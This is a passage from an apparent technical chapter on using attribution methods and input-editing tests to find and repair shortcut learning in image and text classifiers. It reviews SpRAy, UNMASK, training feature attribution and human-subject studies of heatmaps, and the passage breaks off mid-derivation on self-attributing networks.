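1. **Collect scores over many inputs.** Use the same groups, reference input and scoring method throughout. If a shortcut affects 5% of the inputs, ten randomly chosen explanations will miss it 60% of the time, while a hundred will miss it less than 1% of the time.
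2. **Cluster the scores.** Inputs with similar scores may be ones that the network handles in the same way. The groups must mean the same thing in every input. "Lungs" and "marking" do, but the seventeenth superpixel is somewhere different in each photograph.
3. **Name a suspect.** Look at examples from each cluster and write down a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "the marking makes the network more likely to predict pneumonia".
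4. **Change the suspect directly.** Add or remove it and leave the rest of the input alone. Make a meaningless change of the same size to other inputs as a control.
5. **Measure the effect.** Count the predictions that change and calculate the uncertainty.
6. **Repair the data or the model.** The hospital could crop out the marking, collect X-rays in which it appears equally often with and without pneumonia, or retrain the network.
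7. **Retest where the shortcut no longer predicts the label.** An ordinary test set usually contains the same shortcut as the training data, so high accuracy on it is weak evidence of a repair.

### The direct test

Suppose the marking has high scores in one cluster of X-rays (the numbers here are invented). The hospital takes 800 other, unmarked X-rays that the network classifies as healthy. It pastes the marking into the corner of a randomly chosen half of them, and a patch of random grey pixels of the same size into the same corner of the rest.

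| Pasted into the corner | X-rays | Predictions that flip to "pneumonia" | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner's marking | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Random patch | 400 | 12 | 3% |

The difference is 27 percentage points. Its 95% interval is

0.27 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/400 + 0.03 × 0.97/400) = 0.27 ± 0.048

or about 22 to 32 points. The control matters because pasting anything into an X-ray can disturb the network. Here that disturbance probably accounts for about 3 of the 30 points.

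The hospital can now claim that adding the marking to X-rays like these causes many false alarms. A heatmap alone can't support that claim, because its scores describe X-rays that already have the marking. For example, a network might use the marking only when the lungs already look diseased. The marking would then score highly in sick patients' X-rays, but pasting it onto a healthy patient's X-ray wouldn't change the network's output.

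Bilodeau and colleagues make a general case for such tests. Because of their impossibility theorem, they advise people to define exactly what they want to know and then run the model repeatedly on inputs altered to answer that question. In one of their examples, an investigator must determine whether a model's output stays the same when the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray vary, or changes by at least some chosen amount. A single large change rules out the first possibility for that X-ray. A lack of change is weaker evidence, because the investigator can't try every variation. Even if none of the 400 predictions had flipped, the true flip rate could be as high as about 0.75%.

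The interval in the example covers only the uncertainty from choosing 800 X-rays, not the possibility that a pasted marking looks different from a printed one. The hospital can check this by also removing the marking from X-rays that have it. The test also can't determine whether the network *should* use the marking. Someone who knows how the hospital assigns patients to scanners has to decide that.

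### Horse photographs and COVID-19 X-rays

Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, automates much of the first two steps. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues introduced it in 2019 in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the method as follows:

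1. Compute a heatmap for every image, and shrink the heatmaps if there are many pixels.
2. Calculate the similarity of each pair of heatmaps, for instance as exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between them and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Keep only the links between near neighbours.
3. Use the eigenvectors of a matrix built from these links to give each image a short list of coordinates. Images with strong links between them end up close together.
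4. Run a clustering algorithm on the coordinates, or plot them and look for clusters.

The same calculation works for group scores. Here are invented scores for three X-rays:

| X-ray | Lungs | Marking |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.60 | 0.00 |

With σ = 0.2, the similarity is 0.78 between the first two and 0.0005 between the first and third. The first two would therefore share a cluster, and a person looking at it would notice that the marking scored highly in both.

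In the best-known result, SpRAy found a cluster of horse photographs in which the classifier relied on a source tag in the corner. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older type of image classifier, not a deep network. Attribution pointed to the tag, which nobody had been looking for, but editing the images gave stronger evidence. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a photograph of a car, the classifier labelled it a horse.

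In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found a similar fault, with more serious consequences, in networks that detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The X-rays of patients with and without the disease often came from different sources, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis. The networks were accurate on new X-rays from the same sources but did worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

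That drop in accuracy showed that something was wrong, but not what. Attribution maps highlighted areas outside the lungs, including text markers and the edges of the images. DeGrave and colleagues then altered images to see which changes affected the predictions. They warned that testing at another hospital isn't always enough, because a shortcut may work there too. For example, if both hospitals use portable scanners for their sickest patients, a network that recognises portable scanners could pass the test. The retest therefore needs data in which someone has deliberately removed the correlation between the shortcut and the diagnosis.

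### How reliably does clustering find a shortcut?

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy when there was little data and the shortcut was very strong. They trained ResNet-18 image networks on nine versions of five datasets, each with a known shortcut:

- **Squares:** the network has to judge the brightness of a small square, but the brightness of the background also predicts the answer.
- **CelebA Smiling:** a watermark is usually bolder on photographs of smiling people.
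- **CelebA Blond:** gender predicts whether a person has blond hair.
- **Camelyon17:** a pink or purple tint shows which hospital a tissue sample came from, and so predicts cancer.
- **Follicles:** the size of an ovarian follicle predicts its stage of growth, although the correct criterion is the number of cell layers.

For all but the last, they used 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the "symmetric" versions, the shortcut was right for 98% of each class, which left only eight training and two validation images in each of the two groups where it was wrong. In the "asymmetric" versions, the shortcut was strongly linked to only one of the two classes.

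The Camelyon17 results show why the last step of the procedure matters. In the symmetric version, the network correctly classified 99% of the validation images but only 55.3% of the images in a test set where tint and cancer were unrelated, which is barely better than chance.

Delzer and Bender then used SpRAy to identify which images contained the shortcut. They got usable labels for five of the nine versions. The labels for Squares were nearly perfect. For the symmetric version of CelebA Smiling, SpRAy labeled 30 unsmiling people as having a bold watermark, but only six did. It produced no usable labels for CelebA Blond.

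Even these results took a lot of human work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender plotted the images and drew the clusters by hand. The result depended heavily on which layer they used for the scores. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have found the same clusters. Clearer heatmaps didn't necessarily give better clusters, since some of the best came from heatmaps that looked poor.

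SpRAy sometimes found a different pattern from the one Delzer and Bender had planted. In Camelyon17, it grouped together images with a black bar across them, which happened to occur only in healthy samples. In CelebA Blond, it grouped photographs by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these as failures because they were looking for tint and gender, but the networks may have used the bar and the background. Pasting a black bar onto cancer samples would be a simple way to test whether the Camelyon17 network used the bar.

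The study used heatmaps from layers inside the networks, so it's only indirect evidence about scores for image regions. Region scores would probably have been worse at isolating some of these shortcuts. A tint covers the whole image, and a follicle's size and its cell layers occupy the same pixels, so no division of the image into regions can give such cues separate scores.

### Repairing the network

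Delzer and Bender compared five ways to repair the networks:

- **Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR)** retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of images from each combination of class and shortcut.
- **Group DRO** trains the whole network and gives more weight to the combinations with the largest errors.
- **P-ClArC** finds a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the shortcut and removes that component.
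- **RR-ClArC** trains the network further, with a penalty for responding to that direction.
- **Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD)** generates small changes to images that flip the network's prediction. A teacher decides whether the correct answer has really changed. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.

This table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut, in percent. Every method except CFKD used the correct shortcut labels:

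| Dataset | Unrepaired | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| CelebA Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
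| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

CFKD came first on six of the nine versions. Bender helped to develop it, so an independent comparison would be useful. The comparison also favoured CFKD in some ways. CFKD's teacher was a network trained on data without the shortcut, standing in for a human expert. DFR normally uses images the network hasn't seen, but here it reused training images, which left DFR little to learn from because the network usually classified them perfectly.

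Delzer and Bender conclude that methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. But this table isn't evidence for attribution scores, because none of these methods needed a heatmap to find the shortcut. CFKD uses altered images, and the two ClArC methods received the correct labels. The runs that used SpRAy's labels are more relevant, but their results were erratic. With those labels, RR-ClArC's accuracy fell from 79.8% to 68.8% on Follicles, below that of the unrepaired network, but rose from 79.6% to 86.8% on symmetric Squares.

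Much of this variation probably comes from having so few validation images. Delzer and Bender tried many settings for most methods and kept the one that did best on the validation set. With two images in a group, a network that gets half of such images right has a one in four chance of getting both right, so a search through many settings will find some that look good by luck. A hospital in this position might gain more from collecting another 50 examples that break the shortcut than from trying another repair method.

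An average can also hide harm to one group. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD left average accuracy at 75.4%, but accuracy for the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The retest should therefore report accuracy separately for each combination of class and shortcut.

### Testing suspects in text classifiers

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the whole process for text classifiers. Their suspects come from a language model's suggestions instead of attribution scores, but the later steps would work just as well for a phrase with a high group score. UNMASK works like this:

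1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a small piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that are associated with a label. Each pattern has to pass on two separate parts of the data, with a correction for the number of patterns tested.
3. A screening test looks at examples in which a pattern is present but its usual label is wrong. If the classifier predicts that label unusually often, the pattern remains a suspect.
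4. GPT-4o edits the pattern out of a text while trying to preserve the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the meaning.
5. The classifier runs on both versions. The pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it lowers the average probability of its usual label by more than a set threshold and the drop is statistically significant.

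Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, after training them on MNLI, a task in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The statistical tests produced ten patterns, including negation in the second sentence and many words shared between the two. The editing test confirmed nine of the ten for BERT and six for RoBERTa.

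One of the rejected patterns had "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when this pattern was present, but the test did not show that either classifier relied on it. A strong association in the data is therefore not enough to show that a model uses a cue, which is also why the X-rays were edited.

The test also found no shortcuts among 13 sentiment words in film reviews. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express what the classifier has to detect. The result shows only that the classifier didn't depend on those particular words. It may still rely on sentiment words in general, because an edit that removes "awful" but keeps the review negative will probably add a word like "terrible", which should leave the prediction unchanged. These results came from a single training run.

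The edits are less precise than pasting a marking onto an X-ray. Rewriting a sentence can change its length or tone as well as the suspect pattern. When several patterns occurred in the same text, the editor removed them together, so the measured drop is an upper limit on the effect of each one. Of 100 accepted edits checked, 94 preserved the correct label. The main test compares each edited text with its original. A control edit that reworded the text but kept the pattern would help separate the pattern's effect from that of other changes, as the random patch did for the X-rays. UNMASK also misses any shortcut that can't be written as a simple rule, such as a general writing style.

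Ravuru and Srivastava tested the repairs on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed so that word overlap no longer predicts the answer. The best method raised BERT's accuracy from about 52% to 65%, while its accuracy on MNLI fell by no more than 1.2 points. RoBERTa started at 74% and gained four points. BERT's accuracy on HANS varied by more than four points between training runs, so the size of its gain is uncertain.

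They also trained classifiers to detect toxic comments and measured accuracy separately for toxic and non-toxic comments about each of eight identity groups. For BERT, applying DFR with UNMASK's patterns in place of human labels raised the lowest of these 16 accuracies from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study reported 70.1% for DFR with human labels. This suggests the patterns are an adequate substitute, although the two figures come from separate experiments.

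Another repair weakened the link between identity terms and toxicity more than a simpler method that used lists of insults did. For comments about each of the eight groups, it was more accurate than the simpler method on non-toxic comments but less accurate on toxic ones. Whoever runs the website has to decide whether wrongly flagging fewer comments is worth missing more abuse.

### Tracing an error to the training images

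Sometimes the cue that explains an error is missing from the input. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, added a red square to the corner of the training images of sheep, then trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows. The network relied on the square to identify sheep and often classified sheep without it as cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, but it couldn't highlight the square because the test image didn't have one.

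Their method, training feature attribution, looks for the relevant parts of the training images instead:

1. For the test image, compute how the network's error would change with each of its weights. Do the same for every training image.
2. Compare the two lists of gradients using the cosine of the angle between them. A positive value means that a small training step on that training image would also reduce the error on the test image. A negative value means that it would increase the error.
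3. For a training image with a large positive or negative value, compute how the value would change with each pixel. This produces a heatmap of the training image.

For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the heatmap highlighted the square. An engineer could then remove the squares from the training data and retrain.

Bacha and George argue that methods that examine only the test image can't reveal such a cue. That is true of Grad-CAM, but not always of methods that use a reference. Suppose an analyst computes group Shapley values for "sheep" and fills in absent regions from random training images. Some of those images have the red square, which raises the score for "sheep". The plain corner of the test image would get a negative score, because its contents lower the output compared with the training images. With a blank reference,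 the corner would score close to 0, and the analyst would probably overlook it.

The method can also trace errors unrelated to a planted shortcut. In one case, a network classified a sheep as a dog. The two most harmful training images were one of a dalmatian that resembled the sheep and one of a dog and a sheep together. The heatmaps highlighted the dogs. Removing or relabelling such images and retraining would show whether they caused the mistake.

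Bacha and George tested the heatmaps on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. For each of 50 test images, they chose 20 influential images from photographs held back from training. They kept only the highest-scoring pixels of each influential image, replaced the rest with the average, and trained the network on the result for a single step. When they kept 20% of the pixels, the error on the test image fell by 0.078 on average, whereas keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The advantage over random pixels was clear when they kept up to 60% of the pixels, but not at 70%.

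This is good evidence that the heatmaps identify pixels that would affect further training. It's weaker evidence about which pixels led to the network's existing behaviour, because the test applies one more training step to an already trained network. The stated uncertainty may also be too small, because the calculation treats the 1,000 pairs as independent even though each test image appears in 20 of them.

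In a final experiment, Bacha and George trained networks to recognise dogs, ships and cars, and added a coloured patch to between 0% and 100% of the training images of dogs. As this share rose, the heatmaps concentrated more on the patch. To test the shortcut directly, they also pasted the patch onto test images of ships, which the networks soon began to classify as dogs. The networks still recognised dogs without the patch until nearly all the training dogs had it, so an engineer who tested only on ordinary dogs would have discovered the fault much later.

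## Controlled tests of explanations as debugging tools

In the cases of the horse photographs and the COVID-19 X-rays, an explanation pointed to a real fault. These cases don't show how often explanations miss a fault or suggest one that doesn't exist.

To measure this, researchers can plant a shortcut, as in the faithfulness tests described earlier, and train a second network on clean data for comparison. They then ask people whether each network is fit for use, showing explanations to some and only the predictions to others. The detection rate is the share of people who reject the faulty network, and the false-alarm rate is the share who reject the sound one. Here are some invented results:

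| What people saw | Rejected the faulty network | Rejected the sound network |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 20% | 10% |
| Predictions and explanations | 60% | 50% |

The explanations tripled the detection rate, but detections and false alarms both rose by 40 percentage points. People became more suspicious without getting better at telling faulty networks from sound ones. An experiment with only faulty networks, or with no comparison group, would not have shown this.

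### Four planted faults

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested attribution methods on four kinds of fault in image networks:

- a background shortcut, with every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest
- wrong labels on 10% of the training images
- weights reset to random values, starting from the output layer
- images of a kind that the network had not seen in training

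The first network clearly learned the shortcut, since it was 97% accurate at telling sky from bamboo in pictures with no animals.

They first compared heatmaps using structural similarity, a measure that is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For the background shortcut, an ideal map would highlight the whole background and nothing else. Thirteen of the 15 methods produced maps with similarities of 0.44 to 0.70 to this ideal, while the other two were below 0.08. So most of the methods revealed the shortcut, at least to someone who knew what the map should look like.

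The wrong labels were much harder to detect from the maps. For the same image, maps from a network trained on the right label and one trained on the wrong label had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99. This makes sense, because a wrong label isn't in any part of the image. Much as in the earlier randomisation tests, resetting the weights barely changed the maps from Guided Backpropagation and related methods.

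The test on unfamiliar images compared explanation maps for clothing images from a network trained on clothing and one trained on handwritten digits. With plain gradients, the similarity between the maps was 0.70 but the rank correlation between their pixel scores was only 0.001, so the choice of measure mattered here too.

Next, 54 people recruited through a university mailing list played the part of quality testers at a company selling dog-breed classifiers. More than 80% of them had experience with machine learning. They saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether each network was ready to sell. In the shortcut network's data, each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles. These were the average ratings:

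| Network | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Background shortcut | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

With gradients and SmoothGrad, participants rated the shortcut network much lower than the sound one, and most said that the map hadn't highlighted the part of the image they expected. Some still recommended the shortcut network. With integrated gradients, participants rated the faulty network slightly higher than the sound one. They rejected the networks with other faults much more firmly, but mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong.

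Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people relied mostly on the predictions. That conclusion seems too pessimistic for the shortcut, where ratings dropped sharply with two of the three methods. But every participant saw heatmaps, so nobody knows how large the drop would have been without them. Some people may have noticed on their own that all the beagles were in canyons.

### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

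The ideal map in that experiment depended on knowing the shortcut, which an engineer who has just received a network usually doesn't know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore tested known and unknown shortcuts separately in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

The researchers planted three cues: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. The networks sorted hand X-rays by stage of development, graded knee X-rays for arthritis or identified dog breeds. To confirm each fault, they added the cue to images that the network had not assigned to the cue's class and counted how many switched to that class. They called a network faulty if more than 85% switched, and sound if fewer than 10% switched for each cue.

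These are the similarities for hand X-rays, with ranges covering gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation:

| Maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network and ideal map, cue present (higher is better) | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Faulty and sound networks, cue absent (lower is better) | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Faulty and sound networks, cue present (lower is better) | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

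The first row covers the case where an engineer already suspects the cue and examines images that contain it. The maps showed the tag fairly well but not the blur. The figures for the blur are somewhat uncertain, because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison. The paper's conclusions match the lower figures.

A difference between the two cues would not be surprising. A tag is a small object with sharp edges, and anyone who sees it highlighted knows that it isn't part of a hand. A blur covers the whole background and, as with the tint in the Camelyon17 images, an explanation can't score it separately from everything else in the same place.

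Regions drawn by an algorithm can also hide a small cue, as SLIC's did with the codes on scanned documents. Adebayo and colleagues found that segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tested and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

The second row represents an engineer who doesn't know about the cue and happens to look at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps gave no warning of the tag, but the results are less clear, because the maps from the two networks did differ for three of the four methods. Their similarity was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the study's own scale. However, two sound networks trained from different random starting points might differ just as much, and an engineer rarely has a sound copy for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from networks with and without a shortcut, and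 concludes, more hopefully, that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

The researchers also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed networks on the same scale of 1 to 5. About half had trained a model before. Some learned in advance that there might be shortcuts, and others didn't. Besides SmoothGrad, the study included influence functions, which list the training images that most affected a prediction, and TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. A comparison group saw only predictions. These were the median ratings:

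| Explanation | Sound, not warned | Faulty, not warned | Sound, warned | Faulty, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both been warned and used TCAV clearly rejected the faulty network. TCAV has an advantage here because it can score the shortcut by name, but only if someone has thought to include the shortcut as a concept.

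SmoothGrad had some effect. Among people who were given no warning, those who saw no explanation gave both networks a median rating of 4, while those who saw SmoothGrad gave the faulty one a 3. That shift from approval to uncertainty might lead a careful engineer to investigate further. Influence functions lowered both ratings equally, like the explanations in the invented table at the start of this section. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, so a one-point difference is only a rough guide.

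### Highlighting a cue that the network doesn't use

Heatmaps in the 2022 experiment also produced false alarms. On hand X-rays with the tag, the sound network's maps scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for similarity to the ideal map for the faulty network. With plain gradients on dog photographs, the sound network's maps were slightly closer to that ideal map (0.76) than the faulty network's own maps were (0.71).

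In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell 4,800 images of cats from 4,800 images of dogs in three versions of the data. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images, so it was a useful shortcut. The second version had the watermark on half of each, and the third had no watermark.

The first network did use the watermark. The probability that it ranked a random dog above a random cat was 0.92 on similar data but fell to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal. A useful explanation should therefore give the watermark more importance in this network than in the others.

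Five attribution methods, including integrated gradients, highlighted the watermark for all three networks. The watermark's presence in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the relative importance of that area, while whether the watermark had predicted the animal in training explained at most 3%. The attribution maps looked much like the output of an edge detector.

One of the methods was layer-wise relevance propagation, in the same version and with the same settings that had highlighted the source tag on the horse images. Clark and colleagues suggest that such successes may be partly coincidental, because the cue that mattered also happened to be easy to see. This objection does not undermine the horse result, because Lapuschkin and colleagues also added and removed the tag.

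Some of the importance may have been correct even in the other two networks. The network trained without watermarks did slightly worse on images that had them, so the watermarks had some effect on its output. Clark and colleagues used absolute pixel scores. Signed scores for the whole watermark might separate a shortcut, which should push the prediction towards "dog", from a disturbance, which could push it either way, but their experiment didn't test this.

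### How correct does an explanation have to be?

In these experiments, people could fail because the explanation was wrong or because they misunderstood a correct one. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only the correctness of the explanations.

A simple rule replaced the network, so the correct explanation was known exactly. Each input was a wavy line of 200 points. A peak lasting 30 points somewhere in the line made it class A, and a valley made it class B. The rest of the line had peaks and valleys of similar size, which made the important one hard to find without help. A heatmap marked its location, and participants had to look at the shape underneath to work out the class.

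The researchers varied how correct the heatmap was by sliding it sideways, so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right place. They randomly assigned each of 200 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to one of these levels. Each person practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the simulated AI's answer for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be right half the time.

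| Correctness | People | Average accuracy | Effect size against 100% | Described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | – | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | −0.31 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | −0.76 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | −0.87 | 2 |

The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The drops at 70% and 55% were statistically significant. The result at 85% was inconclusive because its 95% interval ran from 14.8 points worse than fully correct explanations to 1.7 points better. Going from 70% to 55% made little difference, and the researchers could rule out a further drop of 10 points or more.

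The averages don't show how much individual results differed. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 answers right, while many others did little better than guessing. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Only 12 of the 23 successful participants could describe the rule, though a pattern in an abstract line is hard to put into words.

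People were also poor judges of their own understanding. At 55% correctness, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at full correctness. Asking engineers whether an explanation is helpful may therefore reveal little about whether it works.

This is good evidence that a more faithful explanation doesn't always improve understanding, at least for one simple task. Every participant saw a heatmap, so the study can't show whether the poor heatmaps misled people or just didn't help them. It also didn't test whether people could find faults, because the simulated AI never made a mistake.

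### Explanations and over-reliance

An explanation could do harm by persuading people to accept a wrong answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting an AI system's incorrect output or inappropriately leaving a decision to the system.

Wrong advice can reduce people's accuracy even without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers therefore need a comparison group that gets the same wrong advice without one.

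*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, so the explanations weren't enough to protect them from the bias. It is unclear whether the explanations also made matters worse, because the biased advice alone could have caused the whole drop.

Two other medical experiments compared AI advice with and without explanations:

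| Participants | Accuracy with AI advice | Accuracy with explanations added |
|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| 76 dermatologists | 79.9% | 82.7% |

The neurosurgeons started at 82.5% without AI, so nearly all of their gain came from the predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, the systematic review that reports this experiment, found that 31% of the decisions they changed because of the SmoothGrad maps became worse. The review also found that clinicians generally rated heatmaps well in questionnaires, but these ratings may be weak evidence of the heatmaps' usefulness.

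The dermatologists' result is more favourable. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that the 2.8-point gain was statistically significant, although the effect size was only 0.29. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. These figures combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they don't show how well explanations helped doctors catch its errors.

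The effect of explanations probably depends on the user's expertise. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on skin diagnosis, in which explanations made lay people more likely to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its wrong advice.

### Why the results differ

A cue is much easier to find when the investigator knows what to look for. The hospital tag was easy to find for someone who chose tagged images and asked about the right class. Adebayo and colleagues recommend using attributions this way, to check a visible cue that the investigator already suspects.

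Whether explanations help also depends on the task. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), people studied the predictions of a network trained on biased photographs of huskies and wolves, then tried to predict its answers for new images. Those who had seen maps from Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or Occlusion did significantly better than those who had seen none. As *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains, the network was wrong on half of the test images, so people couldn't predict its answers just by identifying the animal. But when the same researchers asked people to understand errors on ImageNet, none of the methods helped.

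*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) suggests that heatmaps show which parts of an image a network uses, but not which features it uses there. A heatmap is enough to show that a network relies on the background instead of the animal, but not that it tells two breeds apart by the texture of their ears. Group scores have the same limitation.

People's own beliefs can also affect the result. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) compared two gradient-based methods on a reading task. Both seemed helpful in the usual set-up, but controlling for what people already expected changed the conclusions about which performed better. This is a reason to use unfamiliar tasks like the wavy lines, although they are less like the work of a radiologist or an engineer.

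Practice with feedback may help, but it isn't enough. Everyone in Baer and colleagues' study had 20 practice lines, and many still did no better than chance when given perfect heatmaps.

Participants in the two debugging studies also had to judge fixed sets of images and explanations. They couldn't paste a tag onto another photograph and see whether the prediction changed, which is how the researchers had confirmed the faults in 2022. An engineer with access to the network can do this, so the studies may underestimate how useful a vague suspicion from a heatmap could be. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), some people could discuss explanations instead of only reading them, but asking what a heatmap means doesn't test the network.

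None of these experiments compared group scores with single-feature scores while keeping the network and the attribution method the same. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* came fairly close, comparing a classifier's predictions alone with predictions shown with saliency maps and scores for regions of the face. But participants saw the maps and scores together, so the design can't separate their effects.

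A direct comparison would need sound and faulty networks and at least four sets of participants: one with predictions only, one with pixel maps, one with group scores, and one with group scores and the ability to edit inputs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true detection rates of 50% and 70%, each set would need about 90 people judging the faulty network. The experiment should include a cue that spans several feature groups, such as a blur or a colour cast, as well as a tag that fits inside one group.

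## Building networks that add up predictions from groups

The alternative to post hoc methods is to build a network whose prediction is a sum of terms that a person can examine one by one.

### The argument for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that an explanation of an opaque model must disagree with the model in some cases, because an explanation that always agreed could replace it. If the explanation is wrong 10% of the time, a judge or doctor can't tell whether it is wrong about the case in front of them.

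Rudin also denies that models generally have to be opaque to be accurate. When the data are a table of meaningful variables, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. In one of her examples, a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that some American courts use. Since many models can be about equally accurate, she expects that at least one will often be simple enough to read.

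Her point about imperfect agreement applies best to explanations that imitate the whole model. A narrower claim can be correct even if nobody can follow the network's computation. For example, the hospital pasted the scanner's marking onto 400 X-rays and learned how often the marking changes the prediction, without needing a complete explanation of the network.

Doctors prescribed lithium for decades without knowing how it worked, because trials showed that it helped. By the same reasoning, a hospital should ask for good trials of a diagnostic network and worry less about whether anyone can understand it. But trials measure average performance, and a defendant needs to know whether the court got their own case right. If a clerk has entered the wrong number of previous offences, a short list of rules makes it easy to see how the mistake affects the result.

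The claim about accuracy is also harder to extend to images and text. For example, a short list of rules about single pixels will not recognise a heron. Rudin proposes building an interpretable structure into the network itself, and self-attributing networks are one way to do this.

### Networks whose output is a sum

You and colleagues define a self-attributing network as one whose output has the form

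f(x) = θ₁(x) · h(x_G₁) + … + θ_m(x) · h(x_G_m)

Each h is computed only from the features in one group, and θ is the weight on that term. A group's contribution is its weight multiplied by its h. Three earlier designs fit this definition but use very different groups:

| Design | Groups |
|---|---|
| Neural additive models | Single features, each with its own small network |
| BagNet | Fixed patches of an image |
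| FRESH | One set of words that a language model gave the most attention |

FRESH trains a second network to predict from the chosen words alone, so its sum has only one term.

### Why single features are not enough

You et al. judge a set of scores by its insertion error. They start with every feature at 0, restore some of them, and compare the change in the correct output with the sum of the restored features' scores. The total insertion error is the sum of the absolute differences between these two values over every possible choice of features to restore.

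Suppose the correct output is x₁x₂ and both inputs are 1. Let the scores be a and b. Restoring only x₁ leaves the product at 0, so the mismatch is |a|. Restoring only x₂ gives |b|, and restoring both gives |1 − a − b|. The total is therefore

|a| + |b| + |1 − a − b| ≥ 1

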